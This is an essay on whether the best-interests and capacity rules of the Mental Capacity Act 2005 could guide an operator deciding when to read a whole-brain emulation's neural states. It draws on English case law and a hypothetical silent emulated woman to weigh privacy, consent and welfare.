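# Best-interests monitoring under mental capacity law as a template for inspecting an emulation's welfare

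## What capacity law permits and what reading an emulation's states would mean

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 ("the Act") governs decisions made in England and Wales for people who cannot make a particular decision themselves. Under it, a care worker may check on a man with advanced dementia through the night, or fit a sensor to his door, although he cannot consent to either. The monitoring must be in his best interests, and whoever arranges it must first consider whether a less restrictive option would work as well.

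A whole-brain emulation ("emulation" below) is a computer simulation of one particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour and possibly its experience. No one has made one of a human being. If someone does, the operator, who runs the computers and controls the emulation's surroundings, will be able to inspect the emulation by reading its simulated neural states directly. An inspection might reveal distress that the emulation has told nobody about, but it would also expose a mind to a stranger more fully than any hospital scan can. The question is whether the reasons that let carers watch a person for her own good would justify an inspection, and when they would forbid one.

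### What an emulation is, and how close anyone is to one

The Oxford philosopher Anders Sandberg described brain emulation and its moral problems in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014). Engineers would scan one brain in detail and build a software model of its physiology. When the model ran, its parts would have to act on one another in essentially the same way as the parts of the original brain. Higher-level functions would then arise from the structure, so nobody would have to program them separately.

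That inner structure separates an emulation from a good imitation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate this with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Inspecting the diary model for signs of the diarist's pain would be pointless, because the numbers inside it correspond to nothing in her head. In an emulation, they should correspond to her neurons and the connections between them, so a pattern that accompanied pain in her brain ought to have a recognisable counterpart.

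Human emulation is still a long way off in late 2026. The largest brain map by number of neurons covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced it in September in *A connectomics milestone* and wrote that modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain "remains out of reach". The gap in neuron count alone is a factor of about half a million. The largest mapped sample of human brain tissue is roughly one cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. People had fully checked the tracing of 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

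A wiring map alone is also not enough to reproduce a working brain. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems attracted wide attention by connecting a model of the fly's brain to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* put the model at over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, but the company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), called the fly "very much a work-in-progress". After the September map came out, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined how the virtual flies worked and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The wiring map gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical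 properties of each cell, so modellers guess these values, borrow them from other studies or fit them. One well-known fly model, published by Shiu and colleagues in 2024, gave every neuron the same settings.

Computing power is less of an obstacle than data. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have already run networks of simplified neurons approaching the size of a human brain. Those runs tested whether the hardware could handle networks that large, and did not copy any person's brain.

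### What an operator could read

A carer works from outside evidence: the person's face, voice, appetite and sleep, the medical notes, and what the family remembers. Scalp electrodes and magnetic resonance scanners can register activity across the brain, but neither can pick out a single neuron or electrical impulse. Implanted electrodes can, but doctors use them in people only in clinical settings and only in very small regions. Zanichelli and colleagues found that even in animals, no one had recorded more than 90% of a brain's neurons individually and at the same time. The closest attempts covered about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the nervous system in a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, mostly too slowly to catch individual impulses.

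An operator can inspect an emulation by copying values out of the computer's memory, without surgery or the emulation's cooperation. To run the emulation, the computer has to store a value for everything the model includes, such as the voltage of each simulated cell, the strength of each connection and perhaps the level of a hormone. The program repeatedly uses these values to calculate what they will be a fraction of a second later and stores the result. The operator can copy them at any step, as often as storage allows, and can also examine states saved earlier. Copying a value does not change it, so the emulation would not feel the inspection and would have no way of knowing about it.

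Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates*, argue that indicators of suffering should be easier to find in a computer than in a body, because everything inside a computer can be measured precisely and constantly. Outward signs of suffering, including self-reports, can be deliberately faked. They propose displaying the internal indicators to any human mind living in a simulated world, and requiring it to stop whatever it was doing to another inhabitant once the readings crossed a threshold. The proposal assumes that if digital minds can suffer, something measurable must track their suffering. There has not yet been a human emulation on which to test this, and measuring a voltage would not by itself show whether it corresponded to grief.

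The readout is also limited by the model. The operator can read every value in the model, but can't read any features of the brain that the builders left out. Present models mostly omit neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how whole circuits respond and that are closely involved in mood.

Anyone who holds a full readout of an emulation's state could load it onto another machine and run a second emulation with the same memories and troubles, which nobody could do with a patient's care record. In a passage quoted in Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), Sandberg lists illicit copying among the "undetectable violations" emulations would be open to, and adds that anybody with access to the system could erase or change their mental states. Chomanski builds on this with a definition from the political philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One party is vulnerable to another if it lacks something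 it needs to flourish, can get it only from the other, and the other is free to withhold it. Emulations fit this definition very closely. Chomanski thinks the nearest human comparison is a very small child, except that an emulation might have the mental powers of an ordinary adult and might stay dependent for as long as it exists.

### Whether there is anyone to protect

All of this matters morally only if an emulation can have a life that goes well or badly for it. Sandberg did not claim to know that it can. In a proposal quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, he suggests that we presume an emulation may have whatever mental properties its original had, and treat it as the original should be treated. An emulated mouse or woman would therefore get the same consideration as the original.

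The case for inspecting an emulation's welfare rests on uncertainty about whether it has experiences. An emulation reproduces the causal structure of a brain that certainly did have them, which gives some reason to think that it has them too. This is not easy to prove, and Sandberg expected no agreement on it. But treating a feeling program as an object may mean torturing somebody, which is worse than the effort wasted by treating an unfeeling one with care. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg called erring on the side of care a "better safe than sorry" strategy and said that a suffering human emulation is as bad as a suffering human. *Can software suffer?* (2014) concludes, according to its publisher's summary, that the people who build such models need to safeguard against software suffering. It is hard to see how they could do that without some way to detect it.

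Under this presumption, if it would be wrong to let a brain-damaged person die, it would also be wrong to switch off an emulation produced by a flawed scan. Sandberg accepted that this might create a large population of emulation "patients" that would be expensive to run and have no realistic prospect of a cure.

The main objection is that even an exact simulation may feel nothing, just as a simulated storm gets nobody wet. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum developed a version of this in *The prospects of whole brain emulation* (2022). As Chomanski reports it, consciousness might depend on the way real neurons convert information back and forth between electrical and chemical form, which would make the brain's particular hardware essential. A model that kept the pattern of connections but lost the chemistry would then behave like the woman and experience nothing. John Searle had earlier credited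 brains with special "biological causal powers", but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that Searle asserted these powers without explaining them. Mandelbaum does propose a specific mechanism, though he may be wrong about it.

Aaronson argues that a workable moral code for emulations need not settle whether they are conscious, because so much depends on whether they can be copied. On his account, deleting the last copy of an emulation is as revolting as killing a person, but deleting one of several may be a different matter. This argument concerns death. It gives little help with an emulation that is running now and may be miserable, because having a backup does not improve the running copy's condition.

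The objection may be right, and neither side has a test that would settle it, but it does not justify looser rules for inspections. An operator who reads an emulation's states for the sake of its welfare assumes that it may have a welfare, since the inspection would otherwise be pointless. The operator therefore cannot dismiss its privacy on the ground that it is only software, because an emulation that may have a welfare may also mind being read. This argument is an inference from Sandberg's and Mandelbaum's positions, as neither discusses inspections.

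Under the presumption, an emulation of a competent adult may have all the mental properties of its original, including the ability to decide for itself who looks inside it. A worried operator could overlook this.

### What the Act lays down

Capacity, in the Act, is the ability to make a particular decision at the time someone has to make it. A person may be well able to choose her clothes and unable to manage her investments, or be unable to decide anything while under anaesthetic and recover the ability by the evening. Section 1 sets out five principles that govern everything done under the Act:

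1. Everyone must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it.
2. No one may treat a person as unable to decide until they have taken all practicable steps to help her do so, without success.
3. No one may treat a person as unable to decide merely because she makes an unwise decision.
4. Anyone who acts or decides for a person who lacks capacity must do so in her best interests.
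5. Before acting or deciding, they must have regard to whether a way less restrictive of her rights and freedom of action would achieve the purpose as effectively.

The first three principles protect the person's right to decide, and the fourth and fifth apply only once a carer has satisfied them. The fourth refers to a standard with its own statutory checklist. The fifth, the less restrictive principle, is milder than people often remember. It requires a carer only to consider a less restrictive course, and only where that course would be equally effective.

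In daily care, carers mostly apply these principles without a judge. Section 5 gives a carer a defence against liability for acting without consent if the carer reasonably believes that the person lacks capacity to consent and that the act of care is in the person's best interests. The defence can cover looking in at night and fitting a door sensor. The Act set up the Court of Protection to decide disputes and harder matters about people who lack capacity when nothing else will resolve them.

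Two rights in the European Convention on Human Rights underlie the Act. Article 8 guarantees respect for private and family life, home and correspondence, and public authorities may interfere only where the law permits it and it is necessary for a recognised purpose, such as protecting health. Article 5 guarantees liberty, so the state may confine a person only on limited grounds, by a lawful procedure and with access to a court. Monitoring, meaning repeated observation by any method, mainly affects the Article 8 right, but supervision that is close enough can also count towards confinement under Article 5.

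Under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards (DoLS), local authorities decide whether to approve confinement in hospitals and care homes. Parliament passed a law in 2019 to replace DoLS, but they were still in use when the government issued its guidance *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026) in June, after a ruling narrowed what counts as confinement.

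### A template without authority

Capacity law does not bind the operator of an emulation. According to the government's draft revision of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Code of Practice*, the Act covers people aged 16 and over who live or are present in England and Wales. An emulation has no legal age, and its only residence is the building that houses its servers. More importantly, English law does not recognise software as a person. The law is also unlikely to cover the emulation through the person whose brain was scanned, because, according to Sandberg, scanning a brain in enough detail will probably destroy it.

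An emulation could not take its operator to the Court of Protection, and the operator would not need the defence in section 5, since reading the memory of its own computers is not a wrong against anyone the law recognises. A carer follows the Act partly because she may be held accountable for ignoring it, whereas an operator would follow the same rules only because they are good rules or because a contract, a company policy or a future statute required it.

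Using the Act as a template therefore means borrowing its reasons and procedures but not its authority. For each rule, one asks what purpose it serves and whether that purpose still applies when the person is an emulation. If it does, the operator has the same reason as a carer to keep the rule. If the rule depends on some fact about human bodies or human carers, it needs to be adapted or dropped. Chomanski reasons about emulations in much the same way, moving from cases on which nearly everyone agrees to cases on which nobody has settled views. His conclusion is less favourable to this template, though, because he expects competing institutions to protect emulations better than a single central one, and English capacity law relies heavily on one court and on local authorities.

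Capacity law is still a good starting point because it deals with adults who depend on others for nearly everything, who may be unable to say what is wrong, and who have a history and preferences of their own. Rules for children are written for people who will grow out of dependence, and rules for laboratory animals are written for subjects that have never been able to give or refuse permission. Only capacity law has had to work out in detail how to look after an adult without taking control of her life.

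The Act fits emulations poorly in at least one important respect. People come under it because an impairment prevents them from making a decision. An emulation depends on its operator because of where it runs, and its mind may be unimpaired. An operator who treated total dependence as evidence of incapacity would be misusing the template. The less restrictive principle also needs care, because Parliament wrote it when people could be watched only from outside, whereas an operator can read an emulation's internal states directly.

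### A silence of three hours

In a hypothetical case, an operator runs an emulation of a 60-year-old woman. She lives in a virtual flat and runs 100 times faster than real time. She normally talks to the staff, but today she has said nothing for three hours. The operator can read her full neural state.

She has been silent for three hours on the office clock, which is 300 hours, or 12.5 days, for her. A neighbour who had not heard from a talkative woman of 60 for that long would knock, and might well ring the police. She may be absorbed in a book, offended by something a member of staff said, or in despair, or a fault may have cut off her voice while she calls for help. An inspection might show which of these is true, but it would also expose whatever else is in her mind, most of which has nothing to do with her silence.

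Her speed makes even short delays serious. If the staff spend an hour discussing whether to look, she lives through another four days. If they leave it until the next morning, 16 hours later, more than two months will have passed in the flat. Her speed also makes monitoring more intrusive, because an operator who took readings for an eight-hour working day would have followed her thoughts for over a month of her life.

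## Deciding whether the emulation can consent for itself

The law allows others to act in a person's best interests only when she cannot make the decision herself. If a care-home resident understands what a door sensor does and refuses to have one, her refusal stands, however useful the sensor might be. Nobody has yet asked the woman in the virtual flat whether she agrees to an inspection. Before the operator considers what an inspection would do for her, somebody has to find out whether she can make that decision herself.

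### The test for capacity

The leading judgment is the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *A Local Authority v JB*. JB, an autistic man, wanted sexual relationships with women but had trouble understanding that they had to consent. The court used his case to explain the test for mental capacity step by step. A person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance in the working of their mind or brain makes them unable to make a decision at the time it has to be made. The court first considers whether the person is unable to decide, then whether the impairment or disturbance is the cause.

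Section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* defines the inability. To make a decision, a person must be able to:

- understand the information relevant to it;
- retain that information;
- use or weigh it in reaching the decision;
- communicate the decision, by talking, signing or any other means.

A person who lacks any one of these abilities is unable to make the decision. But the standard is not harsh. Someone who can follow a simple explanation or a picture counts as understanding, and someone who forgets the conversation by evening may still have been able to decide that morning. The ability to use or weigh information is usually the hardest to judge. A woman with severe anorexia, for example, may accurately recite the dangers of starvation but be unable to give them any weight.

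The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had considered judging capacity by whether the decision was sensible, or by a category such as age or diagnosis. Parliament instead adopted a test that the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* call "functional", because it depends on how the person decides. A category test would let an operator rule that no emulation can consent because all of them are software. Judging whether the decision was sensible would let the operator overrule any emulation that refused a well-meant inspection.

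Whoever claims that a person lacks capacity must prove that this is more likely than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities. If the operator cannot tell whether the emulation has capacity, the decision stays with the emulation.

Any finding also covers only one decision at one time, and for her it goes out of date fast. An assessment that staff finish at nine in the morning describes a woman who by noon has lived another twelve and a half days. (Whether she accepts being confined to the flat is a separate matter, with its own test under Article 5.)

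Courts take the causal link seriously. The Supreme Court asked for a "clear causative nexus" between the impairment and the inability. Mondaq's *Lack of capacity to engage in sexual relations* reports that the Court of Appeal overturned a finding of incapacity for a person known as ZX because the lower court had applied the wrong test, although the authorities still had concerns about ZX's behaviour. The required degree of impairment is less settled. Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Capacity Report*, describe a recent judgment as a rare one that examines whether what is essentially a low IQ is enough.

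According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *A capacity masterclass from MacDonald J*, Mr Justice MacDonald held in 2023 that the Act does not require an impairment to be formally diagnosed. The case concerned R, a pregnant prisoner whose doctors found her manner "baffling" and could not agree on a diagnosis. He found that she probably had a learning disability that kept her from retaining what they told her. By the same reasoning, an error in the scan or a badly modelled neuromodulator could count as a disturbance in an emulation's brain even though psychiatry has no name for it, but running on somebody else's computers could not.

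### Helping her to decide

The operator may not treat her as unable to decide until it has taken all practicable steps to help her do so. JB's local authority hired a psychologist to work with him on consent and on his attitudes to women. For an emulation, the first obstacle may be speed. If she runs 100 times faster than a person, a question that takes a member of staff 30 seconds to ask aloud lasts 50 minutes for her, and a ten-minute break afterwards lasts nearly 17 hours. She might well stop talking to staff who communicate with her this way.

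Staff could write the explanation down for her to read at her own pace. With her agreement, they could also slow her to real time for the conversation. This should feel no different to her, except that the people outside would no longer seem slow. She might instead prefer to discuss the explanation with another emulation running at her speed.

She also has to know what she is being asked to accept. In R's case the doctors were proposing a caesarean, and MacDonald J drew up the relevant information by imagining what an ordinary person would ask on hearing that recommendation: why do you want to do it, what are the alternatives, is it safe, what happens if I say no? The same method, applied to an inspection, gives a list like this:

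1. why the operator wants to read her states, and what made anyone worry;
2. which parts of her simulated brain the reading would cover, over what stretch of her own time, and whether it would include states saved in the past;
3. that she would not feel it, and that it might expose thoughts and memories unconnected with the worry;
4. how well anyone can recognise distress in the stored values, and how they might get it wrong;
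5. who would see the results, how long they would keep them, and whether anyone could use the data to run a second copy of her;
6. what the operator might do to her or her surroundings afterwards;
7. what the alternatives are, and what will happen if she refuses or puts off deciding.

The emulation needs only a broad, general understanding and does not have to know how the simulation works. People consent to magnetic resonance scans without being able to explain how they work, and in *JB* the Supreme Court said that demanding more foresight from someone who may lack capacity than from anyone else would itself reduce that person's autonomy.

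An assessment can fail because the assessor left out a relevant topic. Solicitors Journal's *London Borough of Camden v BW* describes a 2026 case about an autistic woman of 27. The court rejected an experienced psychiatrist's conclusions, even though there was no opposing expert, because he had not explored with her the possibility of losing her placement. With an emulation, the topics assessors will forget most easily are probably copying and the consequences of refusal. If the emulation suspects that she will be paused for saying no, and nobody has told her otherwise, she cannot weigh the choice properly.

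Somebody should also write the conversation down. MacDonald J struggled to work out what anyone had told R because the notes were so short. He thought a record should set out at least the decision, the relevant information, how the assessor conveyed it and with what result.

### What her silence might mean

The operator cannot treat three hours of silence as agreement. R had never objected to a caesarean, and MacDonald J gave that some weight in assessing her best interests, but he added that "Lack of objection is not assent." The woman has not refused an inspection either, since nobody has proposed one to her. She may be silent because she is refusing to talk, because she is unable to, or because the equipment that carries her voice has broken down.

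It makes sense to check the equipment first, because that doesn't intrude on her privacy. Engineers can send a test signal down the link and read its error logs, which involve only the operator's software and not her thoughts. If the link is broken, they should repair it and ask her how she is. Like a woman whose phone line is down, she has not lost capacity in the Act's sense, because the cause lies outside her mind and brain.

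The boundary is less clear in an emulation, however, because engineers decide where the simulated brain stops and the interface begins. A fault in the part of the model that drives speech would be an impairment of her brain, but the same fault a few lines of code later, in the interface, would be an equipment problem. Either fault would silence her, and she would be equally able to think in both cases. No court has had to draw such a line. In either case, the operator should restore her voice, by another route if necessary, and let her speak for herself.

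If the link works, staff should try to contact her. They could send a message that takes almost no effort to answer, for example with one button in the flat for "leave me alone" and another for "help". If she presses "leave me alone", she has refused company, and staff can ask her about an inspection later, when she is willing to talk.

The third possibility is that messages get through but she cannot respond, because of something like a stroke, a stupor or a very deep depression. Brain scans have shown that some unresponsive patients are aware. The Act was designed to cover such cases, but as rare ones. According to the *Explanatory Notes*, the first three inabilities are expected to account for the vast majority of people who lack capacity. Inability to respond might be less rare among emulations, since everything they express passes through machinery that somebody else maintains. In this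 case the operator does have grounds to move on to her best interests.

### Reading her mind to find out whether she may refuse

An operator who cannot tell whether an emulated woman is unwilling or lacks the capacity to decide may want to inspect her internal state. But if she has capacity, the operator needs her permission to do so, which means it would be inspecting her to find out whether it needed her permission.

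Capacity law contains a milder form of this circle. Under the Care Act 2014, English councils assess what care an adult needs. She can refuse the assessment, but her refusal binds the council only if she has the capacity to make it, so the council must form a view of her capacity before it knows whether it may go ahead. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, presumptions and doubts* (2026) covers a Court of Appeal ruling from September on this problem. A judge had held that Haringey council could rely on the presumption of capacity and skip a capacity assessment for a man known as T. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that whenever there is reason to doubt capacity, a suitably qualified professional must assess it before the council finishes assessing the person's needs.

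Twelve and a half days of silence from a talkative woman is a reason to doubt her capacity. On the Court of Appeal's approach, the operator could not presume that all is well and do nothing. Assessing someone's capacity before knowing whether she can consent to the assessment is circular, but this does little harm in human cases because the assessment is mostly a conversation, in which the assessor learns what the person says and does. An inspection of the emulation, however, would take what she might have refused to give.

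Reading her brain would also be a poor way to find out whether she has capacity. Capacity is the ability to understand and weigh information once somebody has supplied it. If nobody has explained the inspection to her, her brain contains no understanding of it for the operator to read. At most, a reading might show whether she is awake, whether her brain is sending commands to speak that never arrive, or whether its activity looks like a seizure or a coma. Those facts bear on whether she can communicate and whether something is wrong with her brain, but they would reveal very little about whether she could weigh a choice.

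A brief reading limited to those facts could, I think most carers would agree, be defended in an emergency.

Suppose the link to the emulation works, but she has not answered several kinds of message and time is passing for her. A program could check for signs of coma, seizure or blocked speech, return one of a few preset answers and store nothing else. A passer-by shakes the shoulder of a man slumped at a bus stop without first finding out whether he would object. The section 5 defence similarly covers a carer who acts on a reasonable belief that turns out to be wrong.

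The comparison with the man at the bus stop is imperfect, because he knows that someone has shaken him and can tell them to go away, whereas the emulation would notice nothing. Staff would therefore have to tell her afterwards what they read and why. They would also have to avoid looking beyond the program's answer. If it shows that she is awake and not trying to speak, the operator will want to know why, but looking for the reason would amount to a full inspection. From that answer alone, staff might not be able to tell a woman too depressed to attempt a word from one who is sulking, so they would have to go back to trying to get her attention and judge her capacity from how she responds.

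It would be far better to have asked her on an ordinary day. She could have decided then whether staff may run that one check after a set number of days of silence, counted by her own clock. The Act already lets people refuse medical treatment in advance, in case they later lack the capacity to refuse it, and the draft *Code of Practice* has a chapter on such decisions.

### When she says no

Suppose she finally answers. She says that she has been crying, that she understands what the staff are offering, and that she does not want anyone looking inside her head. If she can use and weigh the information on the list, the Act gives the staff no authority to inspect her. The best-interests test does not apply, even if an inspection would find the cause of her misery and the operator could remove it.

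The rule holds even when a patient refuses life-saving treatment. 39 Essex Chambers' *Kings College NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* explains that a court may intervene only if it is satisfied that the patient lacks the mental capacity to decide. The case for overriding a refusal is weaker for an inspection than for a life-saving operation, because reading the emulation's distress does not by itself relieve it.

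An odd refusal can be a reason to check her capacity, but it cannot be the only evidence that she lacks it. An operator who treated the refusal as a symptom, on the ground that a well woman would accept help, would be judging her capacity by whether her decision was sensible, a test that Parliament rejected.

The operator has a serious objection: because she runs so fast, respecting her refusal for one calendar year might leave her to a century of unhappiness. That is a reason to make sure she understands what she is choosing, to ask her again and to offer other kinds of help. Under the existing Code of Practice, which the Supreme Court quoted in *JB*, grave consequences make it more important that the person understands the relevant information, but the decision remains theirs.

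### Coercion and dependence

Some people pass the capacity test but cannot choose freely because somebody is pressuring them. The High Court can protect them under its inherent jurisdiction, a power that judges developed and that does not depend on the Act.

In Re SA, Munby (2005) had to decide whether the court could continue protecting a young woman from an unsuitable arranged marriage after she turned 18. She had capacity, but she was deaf and communicated only in British Sign Language, which, according to the case comment *Re SA (Vulnerable Adult with Capacity: Marriage)*, nobody in her family had learned. The barristers' chambers 4PB say the court required her family to make sure she was properly informed, in a way she could understand, about any particular marriage before she entered it.

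The power extends to adults who are under constraint, subject to coercion or undue influence, or otherwise prevented from making a free choice.

Seven years later the Court of Appeal confirmed that this power had survived the Act. 39 Essex Chambers' *DL v A Local Authority & Others* (2012) describes a man who lived with his elderly parents and had allegedly controlled whom they saw and pressed his father to sign over the house. The judges wanted the court's approach to be "facilitative, rather than dictatorial", with orders that were necessary and proportionate. In the chambers' analogy, a judge would find an interpreter for diners who cannot read a Japanese menu, then let them choose the dish.

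The newest example is from October 2026. Oliver Lewis's *Autonomy “squashed by coercion”* (Coercive control and the law) describes the case of X, who had fled to England after, on her account, serious abuse by her husband. She then abruptly changed her mind and booked a flight to the Middle East, insisting that she was going of her own free will. The police asked only for what a detective called "some breathing space", and hours before take-off Mr Justice Hayden barred her from leaving. A week later he said that she would probably have been killed if she had gone. *Protecting autonomy* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026) reports that he saw the purpose of the order as restoring her ability to choose.

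An emulation's dependence on its operator does not seem to amount to coercion by itself. An operator does not coerce an emulation by keeping the computers running and answering its messages. In *DL*, Lord Justice Davis warned that the court may not step in simply because an adult puts up with a situation that most people would think unwise. Local Government Lawyer's *Judge decides further orders regulating residence or constraining choices of vulnerable woman* reports a case in which the judge accepted that a 29-year-old woman was under her father's influence and control, but still found that continuing the protective orders would serve no useful purpose.

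Still, an operator can pressure her in ways no husband or son can. It can switch her off, and she knows it, so a polite request may feel like an order. It could also use the access that worried Sandberg to adjust her until she agreed, and she would then sincerely say that the choice was her own.

For this reason, her agreement deserves more suspicion than her refusal. Fear of the operator would push her towards agreeing, so she may agree only because she is afraid, whereas if she refuses, she does so despite the fear. The exception is a refusal forced on her by somebody else, perhaps a member of staff who has mistreated her and does not want it found out.

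Even then, the inherent jurisdiction would be an awkward basis for an inspection. Its purpose is to free her decision from the pressure, which means removing the member of staff and giving her time. Reading her mind does neither, and one of the things X said her husband had done was monitor her communications. In DL's and X's cases, a council or the police went to court about somebody else's conduct, whereas an operator would be asking for power over a woman it might itself be intimidating. Someone independent should ask the question over a channel the operator cannot read. They should ask it quickly, because a week, the time between X's two hearings, would be nearly two years in the flat.

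### Emulations of children and animals

The consent stage suits an emulation of an adult, including one whose original had dementia and would have come under the Act anyway, but it suits an emulated child badly. Even without the Act's age limit of 16, the test would give strange results. A healthy four-year-old cannot weigh the seven items on the list because she is too young, though there is nothing wrong with her brain.

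For children, English law relies mainly on parents and courts, who decide according to the child's welfare, and it lets a child under 16 consent to treatment if she is mature enough to understand it. This arrangement assumes that she will grow up at the usual rate. If the emulation included brain development and ran 100 times faster than real time, a six-year-old would reach 16 in about five weeks, and staff would then lose their authority over her. If it left development out, she might stay six through decades of experience. Part of the justification for overruling a child is that she will later make her own decisions, which a child who stayed six would never do.

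The test fails at every step for animals. Nobody should presume that an emulated mouse can consent, no explanation would help it to, and impairment is not the reason it can't, since a healthy mouse can't consent either. A keeper can notice that it avoids something and take that into account, but this does not amount to permission. Yet the first emulations will almost certainly be of animals, since modellers are still working on the fruit fly.

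An operator inspecting an animal emulation would therefore have to start from the emulation's interests, because it would have made no decision for the operator to respect. The privacy objection to inspection would be weaker, since a mouse, as far as anyone knows, has no notion of a private thought. It probably has less to lose from being read than from what people do to it afterwards.

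## Judging what is in the emulation's best interests

Suppose the link works and the woman in the virtual flat responds, but barely. She has two buttons and has pressed "help" four times and "leave me alone" nine times. When staff answer, she does not seem to follow what they tell her. An independent assessor concludes that, for now, she cannot understand or weigh the choice about an inspection. Someone else may then make that choice for her, provided they act in her best interests.

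Parliament did not define "best interests" in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* because, according to the official notes to the Act, it would have to cover a wide range of decisions. Section 4 instead sets out the steps that anyone deciding for a person who lacks capacity must take.

### Assumptions, recovery and taking part

Section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* first forbids anyone to decide what is in a person's best interests merely from the person's age or appearance, or from a condition or behaviour that might lead others to unjustified assumptions. A doctor may not assume that a woman of 90 is too old to want an operation. An operator would break the same rule by assuming that a program cannot mind being read, or that a mind living alone on a server must be wretched and in need of inspection.

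The decision-maker must then consider all the relevant circumstances, which the Act limits to those she knows about and could reasonably regard as relevant. A carer who doesn't know about a resident's old quarrel with her brother need not consider it. An operator can learn almost anything about an emulation by reading her, but this definition does not require it to do so.

The next question is whether the person is likely to regain capacity, and when. If she will regain it soon, most decisions can wait. The operator should measure the delay in her time, because she has to live through all six months of a depression that lasts less than two days by the operator's clock. Pausing her might help if engineers needed a week to repair a fault, but it would not help with a depression, since she can recover only while she is running. Pausing somebody is also a serious step and would need its own best-interests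 decision.

The decision-maker must, so far as is reasonably practicable, permit and encourage a person who lacks capacity to participate as fully as possible in the decision. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B*, Mr Justice Peter Jackson (2015) had to decide whether surgeons could amputate a mentally ill man's foot against his wishes. The judge already had two good reports of recent conversations with Mr B, but he went to the hospital and talked to him for over an hour, with a nurse there to make sure the judge understood everything Mr B wanted to say. He left with a better grasp of how Mr B saw the world, and thought Mr B seemed glad to have put his case.

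Somebody should therefore visit the flat, if the woman will tolerate it. The visitor could be another emulation running at her speed. For a human visitor, the operator would have to slow her down, and because she can no longer agree to that, the operator needs a reason to do it, though probably not a very strong one.

A further rule is that anyone deciding about life-sustaining treatment must not be motivated by a desire to bring about death. An inspection is not such treatment, but emulations cost money to run, and an operator might be tempted to search this one for evidence that her life is not worth the expense. The rule gives a good reason to forbid an inspection with that motive.

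### The patient's point of view

The decision-maker must then consider the person's own views, as far as they can reasonably be ascertained. These include her past and present wishes and feelings (especially anything relevant that she wrote while she had capacity), the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence her, and any other factors she would be likely to consider if she could. The Act gives none of these a fixed weight, so the courts have had to work out how much they matter.

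The first case under the Act to reach the Supreme Court concerned David James, a musician of about 68 who had gone into hospital with a minor problem and caught an infection there. By the end of 2012 he depended on a ventilator and had severe brain damage, but he still kissed his wife and smiled while turning the pages of a newspaper. The hospital wanted a declaration that it could withhold three harsh treatments if he got worse, including attempts to restart his heart. Peter Jackson, the judge who later decided Mr B's case, refused the declaration, but the Court of Appeal overruled him. One appeal judge thought Mr James's medical interests had to take priority over his wishes. Another would have settled any doubt about his wishes by asking what a reasonable person would want.

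In *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James*, Lady Hale (2013) rejected both approaches, and the other four judges agreed. The purpose of the test, she wrote, is "to consider matters from the patient's point of view". Treatment that could not cure Mr James might still be worth giving if it returned him to a life he would regard as worthwhile. Decision-makers had to consider his welfare in the widest sense, social and psychological as well as medical, and try to put themselves in his place.

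But as Hale observed, "We cannot always have what we want." Even a patient with full capacity cannot compel a doctor to give a particular treatment. The test also differs from what lawyers call substituted judgment, which is a guess at what the patient would have chosen, because his preferences are an important part of his interests but not all of them. Hale gave the example of food. It cannot be in a patient's best interests to get a meal he dislikes when an equally nutritious one is available.

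Hale also explained that the court must ask whether giving a treatment is in the patient's best interests, rather than whether withholding it is. Giving a treatment that is not in the patient's best interests is unlawful. For the emulation, this means that the operator must justify reading her but does not have to justify leaving her alone.

Mr James's condition worsened sharply in the 15 days between his first hearing and the appeal. The Supreme Court held that this new evidence justified the Court of Appeal's result, although that court's reasons were wrong. An operator would have to revisit a decision about the emulation as often as the operator reassessed her capacity.

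In Mr B's case, the judge had to decide how much a patient's wishes count when they are closely connected to his illness. Mr B was 73, and for many years he had heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary. His foot was so badly infected that he would probably die within days unless surgeons amputated it; with the operation he might live for about three years. He lacked capacity because he believed the foot would heal with proper care and would not discuss the alternatives. But he had opposed amputation for about a year, and he told the judge he was not afraid of death.

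The hospital argued that Mr B's wishes deserved very little weight because they were closely connected with the cause of his incapacity. Jackson disagreed. He saw "no theoretical limit" to the weight a person's wishes might carry, which could be very great in some cases and nothing in others. He thought it wrong in principle to apply any "automatic discount" because the person lacked capacity. In his view, Mr B had held his beliefs for so long that they were part of him, and imagining him without them made no more sense than speaking of "an unmusical Mozart". Jackson refused to authorise the operation.

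A refusal from somebody without capacity must therefore be weighed against other considerations, and may still prevail. The operator could not ignore "leave me alone" on the ground that depression or a bad scan had led the woman to press the button. If she has had an unusual way of thinking ever since she was first run, it may be as much a part of her as Mr B's angels were of him. There is less reason to treat despair that began a few weeks ago as part of who she is.

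### Evidence of what she wants

The best evidence would be something the woman wrote about inspections while she was well. Failing that, staff can go by what she told them. For example, she may have learned last week, which was nearly two years ago for her, that the operator could read her mind, called the idea revolting, and then joked about it. Her habits also matter, such as whether she keeps the curtains drawn or changes the subject whenever anyone mentions her marriage.

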